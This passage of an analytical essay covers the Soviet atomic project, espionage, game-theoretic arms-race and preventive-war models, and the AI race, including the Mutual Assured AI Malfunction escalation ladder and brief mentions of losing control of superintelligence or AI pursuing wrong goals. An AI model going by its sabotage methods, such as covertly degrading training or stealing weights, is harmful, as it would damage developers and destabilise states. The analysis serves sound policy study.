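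Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. He proposed promising lines of research at seminars, and his colleagues repeated the work, which was a useful check on the stolen data. Some assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and Kurchatov won a reputation for remarkable intuition. Beria never fully trusted the scientists or what they had built. After the test in August 1949, he asked a Soviet physicist who had attended the 1946 American tests in the Pacific whether the explosion had looked the same.

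According to Carnegie Quarterly, Soviet leaders also knew, thanks to Fuchs, that the United States had only a handful of bombs. He returned to Britain in 1946, so their knowledge of the stockpile in later years must have rested partly on estimates of production. Knowing the stockpile was small may explain why Stalin felt able to risk the Berlin blockade, but it did not make him slow his own programme.

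Kurchatov wrote that espionage let the project skip many laborious stages of research. Bischof reports that Craig and Radchenko call it "exceptionally important". According to an estimate in Carnegie Quarterly, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which would mean that spying shortened the American monopoly by roughly two or three years.

Soviet uranium production offers a rough check on that date. Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, and Holloway says that if they had done so earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have been the simpler gun type, which does not need implosion. A project that knew nothing about implosion could therefore have had enough uranium for a bomb at about that time. The check is imperfect because stolen information had also helped with uranium enrichment.

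Other events also changed the schedule. A Soviet search party found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Later the engineers had to shut down their first plutonium reactor for a year. Holloway adds that the bomb seemed early only to the Americans, since Kurchatov had originally promised it for 1947. Knowing the design saves no time while engineers are still waiting for plutonium, so counting the stolen secrets doesn't show how much time espionage saved.

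The state that holds a discovery may not learn for decades what spies have taken. Oscar Seborer worked on the American bomb and passed secrets about its design to the Soviet Union between 1944 and 1946, but he was not publicly known as a spy until historians identified him in 2019, according to *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019). Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union predate his identification, although he may have told Moscow little that Fuchs had not.

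American efforts to control raw materials also failed. General Groves believed that uranium was scarce and claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. His forces had removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that the Soviet Union was due to occupy. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium, but it searched hard and found large deposits in the mountains on the southern edge of its German zone.

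### An ally shut out

Soviet spying also damaged the Americans' relations with Britain. Roosevelt's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had wanted to limit what the British learned during the war because they feared leaks, but Churchill eventually won a full exchange. The advisers' fear was reasonable, since Cairncross, Maclean and Fuchs all worked for the British government. In February 1946, while Congress was writing a law on atomic energy, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The following month the British police arrested a British physicist who had worked there.

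That law, the McMahon Act, took effect at the start of 1947 and forbade Americans to share atomic secrets with any foreign country. Britain lost the most. The Act broke agreements that Roosevelt and Churchill had made in 1943 and 1944 to cooperate during the war and after it. They had kept these agreements secret from Congress, and McMahon did not know about them, just as he did not know the size of the stockpile. When Churchill showed him the 1943 agreement in 1952, the senator reportedly said that he would not have proposed the restriction if he had known.

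In January 1947 Prime Minister Clement Attlee and a few other ministers decided that Britain would make its own bomb. They did not tell the full cabinet, and Parliament learned of it in 1948 from a brief answer to a question. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. Britain exploded a plutonium bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952, five years and nine months after the decision. The Soviet Union had taken almost exactly four years from its August 1945 decree to test its first bomb, partly because Stalin could put far more people on the work.

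British ministers feared that the United States might leave Europe again, as it had after the First World War, and that Britain would have no influence over decisions on which its survival depended. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had also resented the way his American counterpart talked to him, and he thought a British bomb would prevent it. Nobody in London expected an American attack, so assurances of peaceful intent would not have addressed these concerns. Sharing the technology might have done more, though many ministers would probably still have wanted a British bomb. Full cooperation resumed in 1958, because Britain had shown by testing a hydrogen bomb that it could manage without American help.

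### The American programme that had closed

Excluded states can also respond to a programme that the other side has given up. President Nixon ended American work on biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. Almost at once the Soviet leadership began a huge secret expansion of its own programme. It set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that claimed to make medicines and vaccines, and used it to develop weapons from anthrax, smallpox and other diseases. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

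Many who worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme later said they had believed the United States was secretly running one too. Ken Alibek, a senior official of Biopreparat who moved to America, said he lost this belief only when he toured American sites in 1991. The belief had some basis. The American programme had been large until 1969, and in 1975 a Senate inquiry learned that the CIA had kept a small amount of shellfish poison against Nixon's orders. American counter-intelligence had also used double agents to pass false information about chemical and biological weapons to Moscow. Garthoff later argued that this deception may have helped to persuade Soviet leaders that a secret American programme still existed.

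This is fairly weak evidence that belief in an enemy programme drove the Soviet one. Directors of a secret project would tell their staff that the enemy had one whether or not they believed it, so staff testimony would be much the same either way. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, long before the United States. Scientists also wanted funding. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov pressed the leadership to spend on genetic engineering, where Soviet biology had fallen badly behind, and military money was the easiest to get.

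A better test would be whether evidence of American restraint slowed the Soviet work. The Americans turned part of their main laboratory at Fort Detrick into a cancer research centre in the early 1970s, but Soviet investment rose. This could mean that Soviet leaders did not care what the Americans were doing, or that they took the conversion for a disguise like Biopreparat's. Records of their discussions when they approved the expansion would help settle this, but Russia has kept the military archives closed. For now, suspicion of the United States seems more likely to have made the programme easier to justify than to have caused it.

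### How a few hostile states can make everyone arm

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show how a small chance of meeting a hostile rival can make two mostly peaceful states arm. Each state decides whether to build new weapons without knowing the other's choice. If neither builds, both get a payoff of 0. A state that builds bears a cost *c* and gains *μ* if the other has not built. A state that holds back while the other builds loses *d*. Each knows its own cost but not the other's. The cost can reflect more than money, so a leader who wants the prestige of a bomb, as some in London did, counts as having a low cost.

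If a state thinks there is a probability *p* that the other will build, then building is worth (1 − *p*)*μ* − *c* to it, and holding back is worth −*pd*. It should therefore build when

*c* < (1 − *p*)*μ* + *pd*.

In one example, each state's cost of arming is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the gain from arming when the other does not, *μ*, is 1. A state with a cost below 1 will arm whatever the other does, and the other state has a one-in-ten chance of being like this. The remaining nine-tenths of possible states would rather that neither armed.

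Now let *d*, the loss from being caught unarmed, be 8. Since at least a tenth of possible rivals will build, any state with a cost below 1.7 should build as a precaution. That raises the chance of facing an armed rival to 17%, so states with costs up to 2.19 should build too. The cutoff keeps rising by smaller and smaller steps until it reaches a cost *c*\* at which a state is indifferent, given that every state with a lower cost will build. This requires *c*\* = 1 + (*d* − 1)*c*\*/10, or

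*c*\* = 1 / [1 − (*d* − 1)/10].

With *d* = 8 the cutoff is 3.33, so each state has a one-in-three chance of arming, and the chance that both do is 11%. With *d* = 10 the steps never become small enough to stop, so the cutoff rises to 10 and both states are certain to arm, although there is an 81% chance that both would have preferred that neither armed.

Baliga and Sjöström assume that the loss from being caught unarmed, *d*, exceeds the highest possible cost of arming, so their theorem does not cover *d* = 8, and *d* = 10 is the boundary. When *d* is above 10 and costs are spread evenly, they prove that both states always arm, however small the gain from arming alone. The result can fail when costs are spread unevenly. If states with low costs are rare enough, the fear stops spreading, because a state is unlikely to face one.

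A monopoly raises *d* for the excluded state, since a rival with a decisive weapon can do more harm than a rival with a few extra tanks. Uncertainty about the size of the loss can raise it as well. Consider states that think the loss would probably be 6 but see a one-in-five chance that it would be 26. They decide on the average, which is 10. If both sides were sure that the loss was 6, a fifth of states would arm. With the uncertain estimate they all do, even though the most likely loss is still 6.

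Baliga and Sjöström's model treats both sides symmetrically, so it fits two states at the start of a race better than it fits Stalin after Hiroshima. An excluded state in 1946 knew that the United States had built a bomb. With *p* = 1, a state should build whenever its cost is below *d*, so with *d* = 8 the chance that it arms is 80% rather than 33%, without any spiral of mutual guessing. Baliga and Sjöström say that fear cannot spread through such a spiral if everyone knows one side's preferences.

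The model also gives both states the same range of arming costs, but an excluded state that can copy has lower costs. With *d* = 8 and costs between 0 and 10, each state arms a third of the time. If spying halves one state's costs, to between 0 and 5, that state always arms and the other arms 80% of the time. Spying can therefore start an arms race that the states' aims alone would not have caused.

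In a later paper on sides of unequal strength, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019), Baliga and Sjöström find that aggression on one side encourages it on the other when both have little to lose from conflict and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise, toughness makes the other side more likely to back down. A state that alone holds a discovery and expects rivals to give up when it shows strength is assuming the second case. The Soviet response to the American atomic monopoly does not support that assumption.

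### When talking helps

Baliga and Sjöström prove that in their model, cheap talk (free, non-binding messages) can sometimes carry information, though it usually doesn't because hostile states also have reason to sound peaceful. Each state calls itself a "hawk" or a "dove" before deciding whether to build weapons. The states with the lowest building costs intend to build, and call themselves doves so that the other state will not. The peaceful majority also say dove. The states in between are fairly tough but would hold back if they were sure the other would. They care most about matching the other's choice, and they say hawk.

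Two hawks then recognise each other as states that would hold back, and neither builds. A hawk and a dove both build. When two doves meet, one of them may be lying, but with the fairly tough states no longer among the doves, the risk is small enough for a peaceful state to accept. If the gain from arming alone is small enough, an arms race that was certain without talks becomes very unlikely.

The gain has to be quite small, because Baliga and Sjöström's equations have no solution of this kind with the original gain of 1. If *d* = 12 and the gain is cut to 0.1, neither state arms about 63% of the time, both arm 12% of the time, and in the other 24% or so a lying dove arms against a state that trusted it. If the gain is 0.01, peace results about 85% of the time. Their example of a lying dove is Hitler, who in 1935 signed a naval agreement with Britain, which he did not intend to keep, limiting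 his fleet to 35% of the British one.

Talks work best when a state would gain little from being the only one armed. Governments believe the opposite about a discovery that might let one of them dominate the rest. Talks also cannot remove the risk of deception, and any arrangement that prevents some races will leave some trusting states exposed.

### Racing for artificial general intelligence

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, applies a simpler model to AI. Two countries are trying to build AI that could replace people in most economic and military tasks. Each either develops it at a normal pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first to succeed gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If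 only one accelerates, the slower one has a probability *x* of being first, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, representing accidents, misuse or war.

Accelerating against a slower rival therefore raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than the disaster cost *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had. If the gain is less than *c*, they are in a coordination game, in which each holds back if it expects the other to. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 24, so they are in the dilemma if *c* is 10 but not if it is 30.

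Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries know these numbers and agree on them. Even in the coordination game, a country should accelerate if it expects its rival to, because it will suffer the shared cost anyway. With a disaster cost of 30, it should hold back only if it thinks its rival is less than 20% likely to accelerate. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each country is unsure how the other weighs risk against reward, and a modest suspicion can be enough to make both accelerate, even though both would be safer at the normal pace.

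In the arms-race model, each country bears the cost of its own arming, and a large loss from being caught unarmed gives it a reason to arm. In RAND's model, acceleration endangers both countries, so a greater danger is a reason for restraint. A government that fears subjugation more than accidents will still race. Abraham and colleagues assume that the country that comes second gets some benefit, because the technology spreads. If that country expected to lose its independence instead, its payoff *B* might be −100. The extra reward from accelerating would then rise from 24 to 60, enough to restore the dilemma at a disaster cost of 30.

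In a version of the model with many rounds, both countries earn something from ordinary AI until the breakthrough comes. Restraint is easier if careful development brings high returns in the meantime and the breakthrough seems distant. With the figures above and a disaster cost of 10, careful development has to earn about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone if the chance of a breakthrough in each round is 10%, and 14 more if it is 50%. Agreements to go slowly would therefore be hardest to keep when the breakthrough looked closest. A threat to retaliate can also support restraint, but only if each country can detect that the other has accelerated.

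Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model's main omissions include unequal payoffs, private information and countries that read the same evidence differently, all of which a monopoly involves. In their model, the two countries start level, with an equal chance of success at the normal pace, whereas an excluded state starts behind and may not know how far. In both models, a state can only race or hold back, so neither can show what a government would do if it thought it was too far behind to catch up.

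## The argument for attacking before the monopoly pays off

An excluded state that thinks it is too far behind to catch up can also attack while the holder's lead is still small. This would be a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival that is not about to strike from becoming stronger, whereas a pre-emptive attack tries to land the first blow in a war that already seems certain. The holder may also consider a preventive attack, because it can expect its monopoly to end. Some Americans argued for one between 1945 and 1950, and since 2024 several writers have asked whether China or the United States might attack the other's AI projects for similar reasons.

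### Why well-informed states can still fail to agree

War destroys lives and wealth, so there is usually some settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to reach it. One of his answers is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal that beats war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it and nobody will be able to prevent that. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. As Patell and Guest point out, states in Powell's account can end up fighting even when each knows everything about the other.

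An example with made-up numbers (not Fearon's or Powell's) shows how this happens. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 now and 1 in each of ten later periods, or 11 in all. If the excluded state fights today, it wins the whole prize with probability 0.5, and each side loses 1 from the war itself. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 11 − 1 = 4.5 to the excluded state. With probability *q*, the holder's discovery will pay off in the next period and cut the excluded state's chance of winning a later war to 0.1.

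Now suppose the excluded state waits, and the holder gives it the whole of today's prize to keep it quiet. From the next period on, the holder only has to offer enough to prevent a war. If the discovery has come to nothing, a war over the remaining ten periods would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the excluded state, so it can hold out for that much. If the discovery has paid off, a war would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, and it can hold out for nothing. Waiting is therefore worth at most

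1 + 4(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*.

This is less than 4.5 once *q* exceeds one in eight, and then the excluded state does better to attack.

War leaves each side with 4.5, while splitting the prize equally in every period would give each 5.5. The holder could sincerely promise an equal split. But once the discovery delivered its benefits, the holder would gain by keeping everything, and the excluded state could no longer punish it.

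The result depends heavily on how much a war would cost:

| Cost of war to the excluded state | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Attack pays if the chance of a breakthrough exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.5 | 5 − 4*q* | 1 in 8 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4 − 3*q* | 1 in 6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 − 2*q* | 1 in 4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 − *q* | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 1 | Never |

Attacking is not worthwhile at any *q* once the loss from war reaches 4.5. A defence ministry that plans for the worst will tend to assume a higher *q*, but to be consistent it should also assume the worst about the war. Against a rival with nuclear weapons, that assumption would make waiting the better choice.

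The speed of the shift in power also matters. Suppose the excluded state's chance of winning is certain to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, dropping by 0.04 in each of the ten later periods. The holder can then keep the peace by handing over 0.9 of today's prize, 0.82 of the next one, and less each period after that. It can't do this if the whole fall comes at once, because it has only today's prize to give, which isn't enough. In this example the excluded state will accept an expected fall of up to 0.05 in the first period without attacking, which is equivalent to a one-in-eight chance of losing 0.4. So a discovery that strengthens its holder slowly is much less likely to provoke an attack than one that may do so suddenly.

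### The American debate, 1945 to 1950

The Soviet Union had no good way to strike American atomic plants during the monopoly, so it never really faced this choice. The United States faced it from the other side, as the stronger state that expected its advantage to shrink.

Early in 1946, General Groves, who had run the bomb project, argued in a memorandum on the future of the army that a realistic United States would not let any power that was not a firm ally make atomic weapons. If such a power started, it would destroy that power's capacity to make them before it became a threat. Since Groves expected the Soviet Union to need twenty years to build a bomb, he had little reason to press for action soon.

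The philosopher Bertrand Russell was the most famous civilian on this side. He usually proposed that the West threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, and he thought that Moscow would probably give way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) simplifies his position a little by saying that he proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to thwart its rise.

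Even with a monopoly, the United States had limited military prospects. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed the planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe. The CIA also expected the Soviet bomb later than it came, which made waiting look safe.

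Public calls for war grew loudest after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned the speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after a newspaper reported his offer to destroy the Soviet atomic sites if ordered. President Truman said in a broadcast on 1 September that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

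By then the government had already considered and rejected the idea. NSC-68, a secret review of strategy that the State and Defense Departments sent to Truman in April 1950, compared four courses: carrying on as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up. It forecast that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by 1954, enough to do the United States serious damage. It still advised against war, mostly because war would probably not work. It argued that an atomic attack would be a heavy blow but probably would not force the Kremlin to give in, and that Soviet forces could probably still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also warned that many Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant, that allies would recoil from it, and that a military victory would leave the contest between the two political systems unsettled. NSC-68 recommended the build-up, along with readiness to strike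 first if a Soviet attack was clearly on its way, which would be pre-emption.

NSC-68 accepted that the American position would get worse, but argued against attacking because the chance of winning was too low and the losses would be too great. This is decent evidence that a government can see its advantage closing and still decline to attack. Washington declined again in the early 1960s, when, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, it seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme. But the case for restraint in 1950 relied on the weakness of the atomic arsenal, so it is weaker evidence of what a government would do if it believed that a quick strike with few losses would be enough.

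### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI has made such attacks possible. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. His co-authors are Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that raced to build it could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, and would put everybody in danger if it lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to disable the project before it is finished. Because each state can foresee this, none can expect a bid for sole control to succeed. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

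They set out an escalation ladder, from the mildest actions to the most severe:

| Step | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, breaking into staff phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model's parameters, degrading its training, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Attacking data centres or the power plants that supply them, deleting code |
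| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Striking many data centres at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

They think physical attack is probably unnecessary. Training a large model is unpredictable even without interference, so sabotage can pass for bad luck. The closest precedent they cite is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant.

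A state could try to protect its project, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that it would succeed. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and make it hard to cool the chips or add more later. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction or threaten something else. Hendrycks and colleagues use this argument against a US congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. They imagine a compound in the American desert that any satellite could see and whose staff would necessarily include many Chinese nationals. They don't believe that China would wait for the result.

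Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM describes the present, but that states should maintain it, much as Washington and Moscow protected mutual vulnerability by restricting missile defences in 1972. They argue that states should agree not to build fortified data centres, and should explain their escalation ladders to each other so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. States should also put data centres far from cities and keep large stocks of AI chips away from reckless governments. The threat of sabotage would give each side leverage to demand inspections, which would help it spare data centres that only run ordinary consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site was breaking the rules, which would ease the tradeoff between transparency and security.

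Suppose the excluded state in the earlier example can, instead of fighting, give up 0.1 of its payoff for an operation that stops the discovery nine times out of ten. Its expected payoff is then 4.9 − 0.4*q*, which is better than war unless the breakthrough is certain. Sabotage is also better than waiting once *q* exceeds one in 36, whereas war was better than waiting only above one in eight. The option of sabotage therefore makes open war less attractive but hostile acts of some kind more likely. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the victim retaliates and lowers the excluded state's payoff by 1, sabotage is better than waiting only when *q* exceeds one in twelve, and war is better than sabotage when *q* exceeds one in two. The stability of MAIM therefore depends a good deal on how victims respond.

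### Can rivals see enough and strike lightly enough?

MAIM's critics doubt that a rival would know when to act. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher who had already criticised MAIM, argues that intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attack. A nuclear programme has a few visible stages, such as the first reactor and the first test, whereas a government watching an AI company sees a series of better models.

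Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They think that spying on AI companies is easy, and that an undisclosed flaw in an office messaging program or a phone would be enough to get into most of them. They also single out as especially dangerous an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people, perhaps fast enough to compress a decade of progress into a year. This could serve as a threshold, but it would happen inside computers that were already running, and a company's AI systems could take over its research gradually, with no clear date on which people were no longer needed. The escalation ladder describes what might happen to a rival but doesn't specify what would trigger it.

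Secrecy also conflicts somewhat with deterrence. Deterrence requires each side to know that the other is ready to sabotage it, as Hendrycks and colleagues say. Yet part of the appeal of covert sabotage is that the victim may never realise what went wrong. A government that blames a failed training run on its engineers learns nothing about the danger of trying again. Covert sabotage can slow a project, but it deters only if the saboteur is occasionally caught or admits to it.

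The RAND essay's objection about escalation is that if quiet methods fail, the basic threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that a rival need not hit hundreds, since most computing power for AI sits in large data centres and the rival could start with their cooling or electricity. Whether that would be enough depends on how quickly the victim could move its work elsewhere. A country that had spread its computing over many sites could probably recover from the loss of a few.

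Karl Mueller of RAND discusses how to deter such attacks in one of the five papers collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match or outdo people across a broad range of tasks. Mueller says that threats of retaliation work poorly against an attacker who expects to remain hidden. Threatening to retaliate in kind is also weak against a state that is losing the race, which might welcome damage to both countries' AI industries because it would lose less than its rival. To deter that state, the leader would have to threaten something worse than damage to the state's AI sector, but nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over a small or ambiguous act of sabotage. Mueller also warns that drawing an exact red line can invite a rival to go right up to it.

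Rivals must also believe that the leader is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, or they will have no reason to take these risks. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might prefer to follow closely, let the Americans do the expensive pioneering work, and put the results to use faster. In that case they would want American laboratories to keep running, and would spy on them rather than sabotage them. They may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

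Hendrycks hasn't accepted that trust could replace the threat. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 piece by Hendrycks and Khoja, which claims that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". They object that the piece overlooks the possibility of deliberately building such trust. MAIM has an advantage over promises, because a state that can disable its rival's project doesn't have to believe anything its rival says, although it does have to know what the project is.

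*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, models the race as a series of games and works out which strategies the players are most likely to choose in each. When Root adds cumulative risks that everybody shares, such as misuse or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, the players can have reason to cooperate in limiting the spread of the technology. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), instead recommends making the United States harder to hurt, whoever wins the race and however fast it goes, through a more resilient AI industry and defences against new AI-enabled weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues would regard some of this as destabilising, because a country whose AI projects can survive sabotage is free to bid for a monopoly.

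### Would nuclear weapons still protect the loser?

Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, argues in the same collection that AGI would probably not create one on this scale. It would do so only if a rival feared that AGI could take away its ability to destroy the holder's cities. Fearon says the holder would need either a first strike that destroyed every weapon or a nearly perfect defence, and he thinks neither is likely.

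A disarming first strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed. If a strike needs 1,000 independent steps to succeed and each is 99.9% reliable, the whole strike works about 37% of the time. To reach 99%, each step would have to be about 99.999% reliable. Real steps would not be independent, and an attacker could send several missiles at each target. But linked failures could also ruin the whole strike at once, and because nobody could rehearse it in full, the attacker couldn't know its true odds.

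The defender can also make an attack harder without having AGI itself. It can add decoys, move its launchers at random, and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Random movement is hard to counter because no intelligence can predict a coin toss in a private room without physical information about it. If submarines became easy to find in the open ocean, as Team B feared in 1976, the nuclear powers could keep them in large lakes. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs into the other country or send them by underwater drone. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences.

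Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict after them to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. If Fearon is right, getting to AGI first would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival or give it much power to coerce one. The cut from 0.5 to 0.1 in the example would not happen, at least over anything vital. States would then have little reason to race for a monopoly or to attack a state that had one.

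He concedes that he isn't sure anything could be done if AGI could brainwash or extort the people who control nuclear weapons. He considers this far-fetched, and objects to arguments that allow AGI any power that physics permits, since no policy could answer them. He also doubts that trying to define superintelligence is useful. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and compare humans speculating about superintelligence to gorillas wondering how people might defeat them.

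Fearon's argument is strongest against near-term AI, where he can point to specific countermeasures, and it gets weaker the more one assumes about superintelligence. It also concerns AGI's actual capabilities, but a frightened government will act on its beliefs about them. Fearon thinks even a leader who came to believe a first strike was more likely to succeed would probably not attack deliberately. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

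### How likely is an attack?

The RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash have studied this question in most detail, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They ask whether AGI could tempt states to go to war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to rivals. They identify the variables that make preventive wars more or less likely in general, then consider how each would apply to AGI. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash's assessment at the low end of the published range and that of Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

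Whether the race for advanced AI makes war more likely depends largely on what leaders believe. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, summarised the answer given in a later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter saw a problem here for anyone who advises governments, because officials need to understand how much AI might change, but the better they understand it, the more reason they may see to attack. Keeping them ignorant would hardly help, since they would then also neglect the other dangers, and a government can find out what its rival is building without anyone's advice.

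Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give reasons to expect restraint. They describe superintelligence as still only a theoretical possibility, which policymakers are likely to dismiss as science fiction. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they also note that states have fought preventive wars against rising rivals before, and that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. They think an attack would be most likely if it became clear that a rival's AI systems were improving themselves very quickly. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could make a crisis there more dangerous, even if neither government would have attacked a data centre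 for its own sake.

The most plausible danger is probably an attack smaller than the phrase "preventive war" suggests. A government with doubts about the prize and a nuclear-armed opponent will prefer an attack that commits few resources and that it can deny. Mueller lists possible targets that include chip factories, electricity supplies, researchers and investors as well as data centres, and methods that range from missiles to manipulation and assassination. To prevent all of this, a state would have to guard a very large number of targets, while an attacker needs only one that it has missed.

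### Would going faster make it safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, opens the collection by disagreeing with most of this literature. She thinks the dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states know something important is coming but can't tell how close anyone is. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter period of ambiguity would give states less time to miscalculate. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and if rivals worked from similar forecasts, they would misread each other less often.

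Her case assumes that governments and competing companies can see enough, such as test results and the scale of training, to follow each other's progress. She accepts that a state which discloses while its rival hides could fall behind, and that China might prefer secrecy. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues the opposite in the next paper. He says that competition is already making companies cut corners. By 2025 their reports described outside testing that lasted days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held back finished models for many months. A faster race would give them still less time.

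Even if Kreps is right about openness, it only helps prevent wars that start because states misjudge each other, which is one of the two causes of war in Fearon's theory. In the example above, the excluded state attacks because it knows exactly how likely it is to lose its bargaining power, so showing it that the breakthrough is close could make an attack more likely. Speed can also be harmful in itself, because a holder can compensate a rival for a slow loss of power but not for a sudden one. However, a very short race may leave rivals no time to organise an attack. A government relying on this would have to keep its progress secret, which is the opposite of what Kreps recommends.

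### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence could also give rival states a reason to attack. Supporters of racing want the United States to build superintelligence before China does because they assume that the first state to have it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what a rational Chinese or Russian government would do on learning of an American project. It would see a threat to its existence, and it might judge that a limited cyber or conventional attack on data centres or chip factories was less dangerous than letting the project finish.

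Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not understand how important superintelligence is, but that contradicts the second assumption. The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. Or rivals might think they could win the race themselves, in which case the United States could easily lose it. Supporters of racing also state its aims publicly, so those aims can't be kept secret. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who in 2024 wrote hopefully of "robust military superiority" for democracies and an "eternal 1991".

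A state that escaped attack would face two further dangers. Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if it improves too quickly for rivals to keep up, and people are most likely to lose control of it when it improves that quickly. If they kept control, whoever ran the system would hold enormous power at home, which Katzke and Futerman think would probably destroy the democracy that the project was supposed to defend. They conclude that racing is a trust dilemma, like the stag hunt, and not a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement that each side could verify would be enough to stop the race.

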